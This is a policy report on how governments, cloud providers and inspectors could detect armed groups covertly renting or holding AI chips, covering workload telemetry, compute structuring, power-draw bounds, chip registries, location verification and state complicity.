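Banks have made these checks for decades, under international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. When banks have to report transactions above a certain size, some launderers avoid the report by breaking a large payment into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Customers could evade a rule that only checks those above a certain amount of compute in the same way.

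A bank cannot reliably tell from its own records how many concealed customers it catches. It can count the customers it turns away, but some of them are innocent, and a front company that passes looks just like an honest company in the bank's files. Many refusals may therefore mean that the check works well or that it rejects too many honest customers. A better test would be to send in customers with known false identities and count how many get through. Cloud providers could run such tests on themselves quite cheaply.

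The checks burden honest customers with paperwork, delays and refusals. Some banks have dropped whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms and charities that work in war zones, because checking each one cost more than the business was worth. Cloud providers could treat Iraqi, Lebanese or Libyan companies the same way. That would hurt ordinary software firms in those countries but do little to stop a militia with a front company elsewhere.

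### What the provider can see of the work

Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, and their contracts forbid it except in special cases, such as a legal order. But they still have a lot of technical information. The table uses Heim and colleagues' categories. The last column is an inference about a group that rents one eight-chip server to run a downloaded model.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? | What it would show here |
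|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips rented and hours of use** | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | Eight chips, rented by the month |
| **Power draw and traffic between servers** | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, usually by making the work less efficient | Up to about 10 kW, and no traffic to other servers |
| **How busy the chips and their memory are** | Some providers do | Partly, usually by making the work less efficient | More activity when people are using the model |
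| **Code, data and model** | No | No need to | Nothing, because the provider can't see it |

The billing records are enough to set an upper limit on the work. Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting". At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, the server could perform at most this much in 30 days:

8 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/500 of the EU's threshold for notifying a training run. The provider bills for the total, so the customer can't hide it. But the total doesn't show whether the chips trained a model, ran one or sat idle.

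How much the provider can see also depends on what the customer rents. Some customers rent a "bare metal" server, on which they install and manage all the software themselves. The provider still controls the network, but it may lose the readings it would normally take from inside the machine.

### Telling training from other work

Training produces a recognisable physical pattern. When a chip is only running a model, it passes data through the model once. In training, the chip must also calculate how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the pass.

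Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's basic readings are enough to reveal hidden training. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The 1,404 runs totalled about 117 GPU-hours and included training, running AI models, and other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A program trained on these readings separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training.

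Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training jobs and improving the program in response. To simulate new disguises, they tested the program on types left out of its training data. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with inside knowledge of the program. Detection rates for these insider disguises alone ranged from 43% to 87%. The program detected at least 99.6% of disguised training jobs that ran on several chips, so the jobs it missed were mostly small ones on a single chip.

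These are good results for a method that needs almost no resources to run, but a commercial data centre would be a harder test. Heim and colleagues discuss earlier programs that reached 95% accuracy in recognising ten types of AI model. They warn that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, while real customers' work varies more. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high if every mistake leads to a report to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's program makes fewer mistakes, but they also created their own test jobs.

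The program detects only whether a chip is training a model. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not flag a small group that just runs a downloaded model.

### Splitting a job across accounts

In compute structuring, a developer splits a large training run across accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split transactions. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect it. They assume that fewer than ten providers worldwide can host frontier training, that all of them check their customers' identities, and that they share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator. The records could use customer codes instead of names.

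The method first compares each job with three limits, on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between servers. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations is deliberately low so that it still flags the pieces of a split training run. If the law sets a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for individual jobs.

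The program then adds up a customer's potential training jobs that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches a set limit, the customer is due for an inspection.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that a frontier training run below it would take three to four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and three years, the limit comes to:

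10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 95 million seconds ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s

A customer with 100 H100s would be at a tenth of that limit.

Nobody has tested the method on real or simulated customers, so it has no measured detection rate. Seferis and Fist consider the ways of splitting or disguising a training run and argue that their method would catch each one. Their best argument is that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. This is convincing for a single customer whose total compute use is visible.

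The method is less convincing for a customer with several identities. It is designed to analyse workloads, but it still relies on the provider knowing who its customers are, because the program adds up jobs under one customer code at a time. If three front companies each ran a third of a job and no identity check connected them, the program would treat them as three smaller customers and might never combine the totals.

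Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their approach doesn't handle training spread over sites that exchange almost no data, or cheap modification of an open-weight model, for instance to remove its safety training. The second case is much closer to what a small non-state user might do.

Heim and colleagues think splitting is difficult for a different reason. If the threshold is just above the size of today's largest training runs, a developer of the next generation of models would have to spread the work over more than ten large providers, and there may not be that many. A group that needs 100 chips could find enough providers, but it has no reason to split its work.

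### A small job that breaks no threshold

Suppose a company controlled by a sanctioned militia uses a front company in a third country to rent one server with eight H100s from an American provider. It runs a downloaded model that translates the militia's magazine. At $3 per chip-hour, the monthly bill is:

8 chips × 720 hours × $3 = $17,280

The American licensing rule of November 2026 applies from 758 H100s, and the rental is about 1% of that. Even at full speed, the server stays far below every legal training threshold. A program like Rahman and Tajdari's would probably report, correctly, that the server isn't training a model. The customer also has no second account whose usage the provider could add to this one's.

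A commercial translation agency that rented the same server would produce the same readings. More precise monitoring wouldn't help, because the work is ordinary. The American provider breaks the law only because its real customer is a sanctioned group.

The provider could still look at the details of the account, including who pays, where people log in, and whether the front company has any business that needs an AI server. Each clue has innocent explanations. Many honest companies have an office in one country and staff in Baghdad, and a company may have a thin record simply because it is new.

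The same clues become much more useful once somebody else supplies a name. If the police pass on a tip or the Treasury sanctions the front company, the provider can search its old records for other accounts with the same director, bank card or login address, then close them within minutes. Heim and colleagues value record keeping partly because it allows investigators to trace an incident back to a real person or company. A provider is therefore more likely to confirm someone else's suspicion about a small customer than to be the first to suspect them.

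### When the host is complicit

A provider colluding with the group can invent a customer, alter the bills and report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their method works only if the operator of the chips cannot tamper with the readings. They say this would require protected counters in the chip, a signature on the data it sends, and a secure copy of the monitoring software.

Some researchers are looking for measurements that would work without these protections. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses timing and memory behaviour as signs that a GPU is in use when neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted. Such signs could be evidence against an operator's claim that its chips are idle, but they would not show whose work the chips are doing.

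Inspectors could also use their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. A program used these recordings to distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

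They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the program on each disguise after it had learned only from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect one distinctive step of training raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The operator can't forge what the probe measures. But somebody has to attach the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably need to monitor it on site all the time. A state that tolerates the group is unlikely to allow that.

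Outsiders who cannot enter the building have to rely on people and paperwork. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large data centre has many employees who might talk, whereas a single rack may be looked after by three technicians who are all relatives of the owner.

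Chip sellers, banks and network operators also hold records relevant to parts of the host's story. None of them is likely to recognise a militia's server from its own records, but they may be able to show that the host is lying, for example if a company it named as a major customer has never paid it.

### How much hidden work can a power meter rule out?

If inspectors do get a trusted meter onto a complicit host's power supply, they could try to detect undeclared work by comparing the electricity used with the work the host has declared, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work could escape such a check.

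Some operations use more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. Even when the inspectors know the format of the declared work, it can use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The inspectors have to accept any reading that the declared work could have produced. If that work actually used less energy than the most they would accept, the difference could power undeclared work.

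Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a share of everything the chip could do in the declared format. If *h* is the share that the declared work takes up, the energy limit is:

hidden share ≤ *h* × (highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation + allowance for idle power

The cheapest hidden operation in their measurements cost 0.51 picojoules, and uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds about 0.26. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The worst case for the inspectors comes when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity:

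0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

So the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast.

This is an upper bound, and it assumes that every condition favours the cheater at once. To test how much a cheater could use in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs with the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity. The true limit for this set-up is therefore between 41% and 116%, and even at 41% a meter alone would not be much use.

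The bound falls to 34% if the inspectors can repeat the declared work on their own hardware. It falls to 7.1% if the hidden work also uses as much energy per operation as the measured parts of a language model, and to 5.9% if the inspectors can also rule out the low idle power of a cold chip. But repeating the work only helps if the inspectors know the chip's clock speed, and no independent way of reading it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 100%. The 7.1% and 5.9% figures also rest on assumptions about the cheater that inspectors can't confirm with a meter.

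The measurements also come from individual A100s and from the chip's own energy counter. An external meter would also register cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the range. Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole data centre. If the 5.9% figure held for a site with 1,000 chips, the work of 59 chips, or about seven eight-chip servers, could still go undetected. Power measurements could eventually help expose a host that secretly devotes half its site to training, but they are far too coarse to find a single server used by a militia.

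### Privacy and commercial objections

Companies that rent compute don't want their provider to learn about their models and data. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings contain only physical quantities such as power and temperature, and Heim and colleagues add that providers already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance. These are good answers for readings taken once a second, but weaker ones for faster and more detailed sensors. As Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge, other researchers have used physical signals to work out the design and even the weights of AI models, so a probe that can detect hidden training might also help somebody steal trade secrets.

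Governments could also misuse the records. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. They propose "confidential computing", in which the hardware protects a customer's work so that the provider can't read it or be forced to hand it over. The customer could still choose to prove certain facts about the work. A concealed customer would have no reason to, but the provider would lose little, since it mostly isn't allowed to read customers' data now.

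Reporting on foreign customers can also break privacy law. The European Court of Justice has overturned two arrangements for sharing data with the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments. This might work well for a French company, but if it were extended to a state that tolerates an armed group, the provider would be sending its report to the group's protectors.

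A provider may also close the wrong account, which can shut down an innocent company's service. Heim and colleagues mention an appeals process, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. Either would also delay the closure of a militia's account, but a short suspension during the review would limit both the harm to an innocent company and the harm from a militia's continued access.

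The commercial objection to checks is that they cost money, which small providers can least afford, and that strict rules may drive customers to countries with lax ones. Heim and colleagues respond mainly by proposing to check only the few customers who rent enough compute for frontier AI. That removes most of the cost and much of the intrusion, but it also leaves out every small user. They prefer common international rules to one country acting alone, but worry that governments disagree too much about the risks of AI to adopt them. Governments agree more about terrorist financing, so shared identity checks against armed groups may be easier to negotiate than shared limits on training.

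An American advisory committee on telecommunications security argued that the 2024 proposal to require identity checks on all foreign customers would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. The cost of such a rule would be spread over a very large number of ordinary accounts, and a good front company could still pass the checks. But the rule would not require providers to monitor what small customers compute, and such monitoring would reveal almost nothing about an armed group anyway.

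## Can chips be tracked to their users?

Governments could track new AI chips to their registered owners and check roughly where many of them are, but neither method shows who is using a chip. This limitation matters most when a ministry lends its servers to a militia, because every chip may still be where the records say it is. Smuggled chips are easier to detect because they appear in the wrong place or stop responding.

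### Why track chips instead of buildings?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips rather than search for data centres, because a state could fairly easily hide a site with 5,000 chips. A search would also waste effort, because more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. Some data centres run classified government networks that no state wants foreigners to enter. Chip production is much easier to watch, since fewer than 20 factories make the leading chips.

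Scher and Thiergart considered governments with thousands of chips and billions of dollars to spend on cheating. Their point about hidden sites is even stronger for a group with 100 H100s, because a 100 kW site looks ordinary from outside. Their point about the supply chain is weaker, though. There are still few factories, but the group needs so few chips that a small error in the records could hide them. The world's stock was about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A registry that accounted for 99.9% of them would still miss about 20,000, enough for 200 groups of this size.

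Koopmanschap and Barten see no size at which chip tracking stops working, but they concede that a small number of chips is easier to acquire outside the system, for example during transport. Somebody also has to notice that one server is missing and think it worth pursuing.

Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a limited number of monitored data centres, whoever owns them. This would help with small users, because a server in a militia's office would be a violation regardless of what it was computing. However, for checks on large training runs, they also consider exempting sites with only a few AI chips, and that exemption would cover the militia's server.

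### What a registry would record

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. In Scher and Thiergart's version, data-centre operators report which chips they own and where they keep them, and a central regulator updates the entry when a chip changes hands. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year, but know of no central tracking so far. The table outlines what a registry would need over a chip's life, and how a few chips might still go untracked.

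| Event | What the registry records | Who reports it | How a few chips could drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacture** | Serial number, model and a code for checking the chip's digital signature | Chip maker | Unlikely if the factory reports honestly |
| **Sale** | Buyer, beneficial owner and delivery address | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer | A front company names a false owner |
| **Installation or move** | Building and server | Operator | The operator doesn't report a move |
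| **Resale or loan** | New holder and date | Both parties | Both parties prefer to keep quiet |
| **Disposal** | Serial number and proof of destruction | Owner or recycler | A chip listed as scrap still works |

Tracking is likely to be weakest at resale. A chip maker has a reputation and a few large factories to protect, while the third owner of a used server may be a small trader who has closed the business before anyone investigates. Governments could hold the last registered owner responsible until the buyer confirms the transfer, as many countries do with cars. This would give honest sellers a reason to file the paperwork, but it would not stop a seller from falsely reporting a theft.

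### How spot checks find missing chips

A registry contains only what people have reported, so inspectors would have to visit. They don't need to see every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. In a large batch, the chance of catching a problem is:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If somebody has diverted 5% of the chips and inspectors check 60, this gives:

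1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The same check gives an estimate of the share of chips that are missing. If three of the 60 are missing, the best estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. If none are missing, the true share is probably below 5%. That would reassure someone worried about industrial-scale smuggling, but almost 500 chips could still be missing from a batch of 10,000.

The next table shows how the task grows as the number of diverted chips falls, again for a batch of 10,000.

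| Chips missing | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **500** | 95% | About 60 |
| **100** | 45% | About 300 |
| **8** | 5% | About 3,100 |

Checking 300 chips is still reasonable. For a single eight-chip server, inspectors might as well count all 1,250 servers in the batch instead of sampling, because 3,100 randomly chosen chips would be spread over about 95% of them.

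Inspectors could realistically count every chip held by small owners, who matter most here. If a ministry has registered five servers, one inspector can check them all in a morning. A country that has imported only a few hundred accelerators could have every one checked each year, provided its government lets the inspectors in. Inspectors would use sampling for the big cloud companies, from which a militia is more likely to have rented hardware than removed it.

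The inspectors must choose the chips themselves, at short notice. They should also have each machine switched on and verify its chips' identities electronically, because replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme can pass a visual check. Scher and Thiergart also suggest security cameras, in case an owner moves chips between visits.

### Measuring distance with a signal

If a chip can prove its identity to a visitor, it can also do so over the internet, and the time it takes to answer limits how far away it can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this method, which researchers call delay-based location verification. A full check would run as follows:

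1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and gives the registry a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but can't produce one.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance, because the number is new each time.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took.
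5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. Half the time goes on the outward journey, so for a reply that takes 10 milliseconds (ms) there and back:

maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels more slowly in optical fibre, at about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. Cables also bend, and the chip needs time to compute its signature, so the chip is usually closer than that. These delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could come from a chip that is near or far.

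This precision is often enough for American lawmakers' purpose. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply within 10 ms, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is about 2,000 km away. It could still be in Singapore, Bangkok or Jakarta. Adding landmark servers in those cities would narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of every server that gets a quick reply.

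If a host state refuses to allow a landmark server, the result is much vaguer. Baghdad is about 550 km from Kuwait City, so a signal through a perfectly straight fibre would need 5.5 ms for the round trip. An inspector who can't rule out a faster radio link has to assume the signal travels at the speed of light, which gives a limit of 825 km. Tehran is also within 825 km of Kuwait City, so the check could not show whether the chip was in Iraq or Iran.

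Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could impersonate the chip from another location. They say the H100 has such a key but may not protect it well, and they doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by the most capable states. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years. A faster option would be to attach a small secure processor to existing chips, inside a case that disables the chip if opened. That might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

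Most armed groups would find it very hard to extract a key, so today's protection may be good enough against them unless a state with a capable intelligence service extracts the key for them.

A group could avoid the check more simply by keeping the server offline, since a downloaded model runs without an internet connection. The chip would then receive no challenge and send no reply, and the registry would list it as silent. Investigators would know which owner to ask, but chips that are broken or in storage are silent too, and the last known location may be months old.

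### Why the location doesn't reveal the user

The signature identifies the chip, but the exchange doesn't reveal whose job the chip is running. A server translating hospital records sends the same reply as one translating a militia's magazine. A user who rents the server may also be on a different continent from it.

More precise timing would not solve this. If a landmark server in Baghdad got a reply within 1 ms, the chip would be at most 150 km away, but both the ministries and the militia offices are within that distance. Even if the method could identify the exact building, a militia-linked contractor may work inside a ministry's data centre, as the Iraqi fibre contracts suggest.

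So location checks are well suited to enforcing rules about places, such as a ban on exports to China. Terrorism sanctions target people, so for them location is mainly useful for checking claims, such as when a company says its servers are in Dubai but the servers' replies rule that out.

### Chips that need permission to keep working

Offline licensing goes further than tracking because it limits how much work a chip can do without renewed permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 design by James Petrie that would enforce this limit through the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. An authority issues a digitally signed permit for one chip, with an allowance such as a number of hours of use. The firmware verifies the signature and counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new permit.

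The method is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection. The owner can bring the permit on a memory stick. An isolated chip can't easily confirm the date, so it makes sense for it to count its hours of use instead. A permit would therefore last longer for small users. An allowance of 2,160 hours would last 90 days on a server that runs around the clock, as in training, but 270 days on one that a media office uses for eight hours a day.

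Even so, licensing works better against a hidden server than anything else in this section, because nobody has to find the machine. If smugglers sell it to a militia, the authority can refuse the next permit, and the server becomes useless within a year or so instead of running until it breaks. Scher and Thiergart note that a regulator using such operating licences might not need to know where the chips are.

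Licensing would also give foreign authorities some influence over a tolerant host state after delivery. An authority could make renewal conditional on an inspection, so a ministry that turned inspectors away would lose the use of servers it already had, whereas a trade blacklist would affect only its future purchases. But if the authority suspected nothing, the ministry could keep renewing its licenses while letting the militia use the servers.

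Licensing would also put honest owners at risk. A hospital's server would stop if the authority made a mistake, lost its signing keys or had a dispute with the hospital's government. Only three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include offline licensing. Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman who supports chip tracking, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

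### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is less ambitious, and in early December 2026 it was close to passing. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Foster and others sponsored a version in the House. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, with the last approval coming on 3 December. She cites unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

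The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, says the text would accept site inspections, sworn company statements or signals from the chip itself.

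The act's effectiveness depends largely on which of these methods the Commerce Department chooses. A sworn statement from a front company is no more reliable than the end-user statement it signed when it bought the chips. Signals are the hardest to evade, and in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found that they were also the cheapest. But the act would not allow anyone to switch off a diverted chip.

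### Nvidia's objections and its software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly meet them, although they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Nvidia's conduct is better evidence that tracking is feasible. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud providers that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". The software is free, and Nvidia will use it to verify the identity and location of chips during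 checks by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program the operator installs on each server reads technical data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Chips from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The software offers no such proof for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays, but Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations in an audit.

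The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the world's stock if each GPU counts as one H100, and perhaps 1% if most are newer. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but it has not announced a deadline for the neoclouds or a penalty for refusing.

For detecting use by armed groups, the requirement is limited more by which customers it covers than by the numbers. It applies to neoclouds, because Nvidia is under pressure over companies like Megaspeed. A ministry, a state telecommunications company or a private firm that owns two servers would not have to install the software. If a neocloud did install it, investigators could more easily establish where its chips were, but they would still depend on the neocloud for its customers' names.

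Nvidia also argues that diversion is negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has. Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is hard to call negligible. The argument is also irrelevant to an armed group, for which eight chips would be plenty.

### China's objection

Chinese officials have objected to tracking as a security risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers.

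A location check doesn't need a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a number, and the program that Fleet Intelligence installs only reads data and is open source, so anyone can inspect its code. This is a fairly good answer to the fear of remote control but a weaker one to the fear of surveillance, since an American company still receives the data. The Chinese objection is much stronger against offline licensing, because a licence is designed so that somebody else can withhold it.

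These objections could affect small users indirectly. If buyers come to distrust American chips, more will choose Chinese ones, which American tracking rules may not cover. An Iraqi ministry that bought Huawei accelerators would have no reason to install Nvidia's software.

### What is known about who owns the chips

The best public substitute for a registry is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of estimates. It is the source of the earlier figure of 15.7 million traced chips out of 20.2 million. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to everyone else.

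These figures are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips Nvidia and other companies had sold, then divided them among the big buyers using financial reports, analysts' estimates and capital spending. "Traced" is also a strong word for this, since its researchers didn't follow any chip from factory to owner. The estimates are good evidence that Microsoft owns a great many Nvidia chips, but they include no serial numbers, and Epoch AI has not tried to establish which countries the chips are in.

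Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the total. A militia would be far more likely to rent compute from them than to be listed as an owner, and Epoch AI attributes rented compute to the cloud company that owns the hardware. Epoch AI's separate database of users covers only five leading AI developers.

A ministry or a militia-linked contractor would fall under "everyone else", a group that holds 3.36 million H100-equivalents and includes smaller cloud providers, research institutes, businesses with their own servers and state-backed projects. Epoch AI calculates this group's total largely by subtracting the big owners' chips, so mistakes can change it substantially. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a total that was about 1 million H100-equivalents too high because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips properly. The error was as large as Koopmanschap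 and Barten's estimate of all the chips with no known owner.

The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about a tenth of the total sold by the end of 2025.

### Old chips, used chips and gaming chips

If a chip registry started tomorrow, more than 20 million H100-equivalents would already be owned but unregistered. Large companies would probably declare theirs, because they are audited and could lose their business if caught hiding chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that new laws and manufacturers' sales records could get a significant fraction of the rest registered. Buyers of smuggled chips would have good reason not to declare them.

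New chips with better security would take more than a year to make up most of the world's compute, because factories can only replace the stock gradually. Small users could keep old chips for much longer.

The second-hand market will probably grow as cloud companies replace their Hopper chips, which have the weakest tracking. A used server can pass through several traders in countries with no reporting requirement. Someone could add secure processors later, but they would first have to find the server and open it.

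Gaming GPUs raise a different problem, because most of their owners are private individuals. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, covered export categories that include Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*. The 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with around 20 billion weights at one byte each. Tracking every such card would mean monitoring hobbyists at home to catch a very small number of armed groups. Scher and Thiergart warn that covering consumer GPUs could cause major privacy problems. Leaving them out is probably the right choice, but then no registry will cover the cheapest hardware that can run a useful model.

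### When a ministry lends its chips

Suppose a ministry in Baghdad obtains an American licence for five servers with 40 H100s in total, registers them correctly and installs them in its own building. It then gives a militia's media office remote access to one of the servers. Inspectors find all 40 chips. Each chip correctly signs the challenge it is sent, and the response times are consistent with Baghdad. If the chips needed operating licences, the ministry would qualify for renewal.

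If the ministry instead drove one server across town to the militia's headquarters, a full count would reveal that eight chips were missing, but remote timing would not detect the move. A few kilometres change a signal's round-trip time by less than a tenth of a millisecond, far less than normal network variation. To do the count, the inspectors would have to enter the ministry's building, and an official could still say that the server was away for repair.

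Even if the server never moved, a registry would help investigators by recording that the ministry was responsible for those eight chips on a particular date. If a defector or a leaked contract later showed that the militia had been using them, the ministry could not claim that the hardware belonged to somebody else.

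## How could investigators show who runs a site and whether the state allowed it?

Investigators who have found a site still have to connect the machines to an armed group, and then show that the government knew about the site and could have acted. Payments, paperwork and witnesses are the best evidence of who runs it. Proving what the government knew is harder, and the hardest task is showing whether it was unable or unwilling to act. International judges accept indirect evidence of a government's knowledge, but they have required a lot of it.

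### Who runs the site?

Suppose an informant leads investigators to a warehouse with 100 H100s in a city where a militia is strong. One company may own the building, another may own the servers, and someone else may use them. The landlord may never have met anyone from the militia. The operator is whoever can switch the machines off, decide who gets an account and keep the output.

Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared AI site, many of whom don't work on AI. The list includes builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and staff who handle purchasing or legal papers. It was written for sites with thousands of chips, and a warehouse with 100 might involve a dozen such people. Even an electrician who has no idea what the machines do can tell an investigator who let him in and who paid him.

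A single link to a militia proves little, since a commander's brother can own shares in a legitimate business. The case is much stronger if unrelated records lead to the same people. For example, the company that pays the site's electricity bill might also pay the militia's guards, and the accounts on the servers might belong to the militia's media office. Account records are especially valuable because they show actual use, but investigators would need a seized server, an insider or a cooperative provider to get them.

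### Why did the government do nothing?

The government may not have known about the site, may have been unable to act, or may have chosen not to. Only the last is tacit permission. The table lists what investigators might find in each case. Its entries are inferences, because there seems to be no public investigation of such a site.

| Evidence | It did not know | It could not act | It chose not to act |
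|---|---|---|---|
| **Power connection** | An ordinary connection in another business's name | The group seized the connection, or utility staff cannot enter the area | The utility approved an unusually large connection or stopped sending bills |
| **Import permits** | None, or false descriptions of the goods | The group controls the border crossing | A ministry applied for the licence or waived an inspection |
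| **Guards** | Private guards or none | Fighters who have turned police away | Police or soldiers on official duty |
| **Payments** | A front company pays a private landlord | The group collects its own taxes locally | A state contract funds the operator, or officials' relatives get a share |
| **Earlier warnings** | None that reached an official | Officials asked for help or tried a raid and failed | Officials received a specific warning and did nothing |
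| **Raids on other sites** | Police have found few sites of any kind | Police avoid the whole district | Police raid other sites nearby and leave this one alone |

Investigators can put a number on selective raids. Suppose police in one district know of ten illegal computing sites and raid nine of them. If they left one out at random, the chance that it would be the militia's is 10%. If the same thing happens in three districts, each with one militia site among ten, the chance is:

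0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

That would be strong evidence that the police know whose sites they are skipping. It would not show why they skip them, because they would skip the same sites whether they were afraid or had been bribed.

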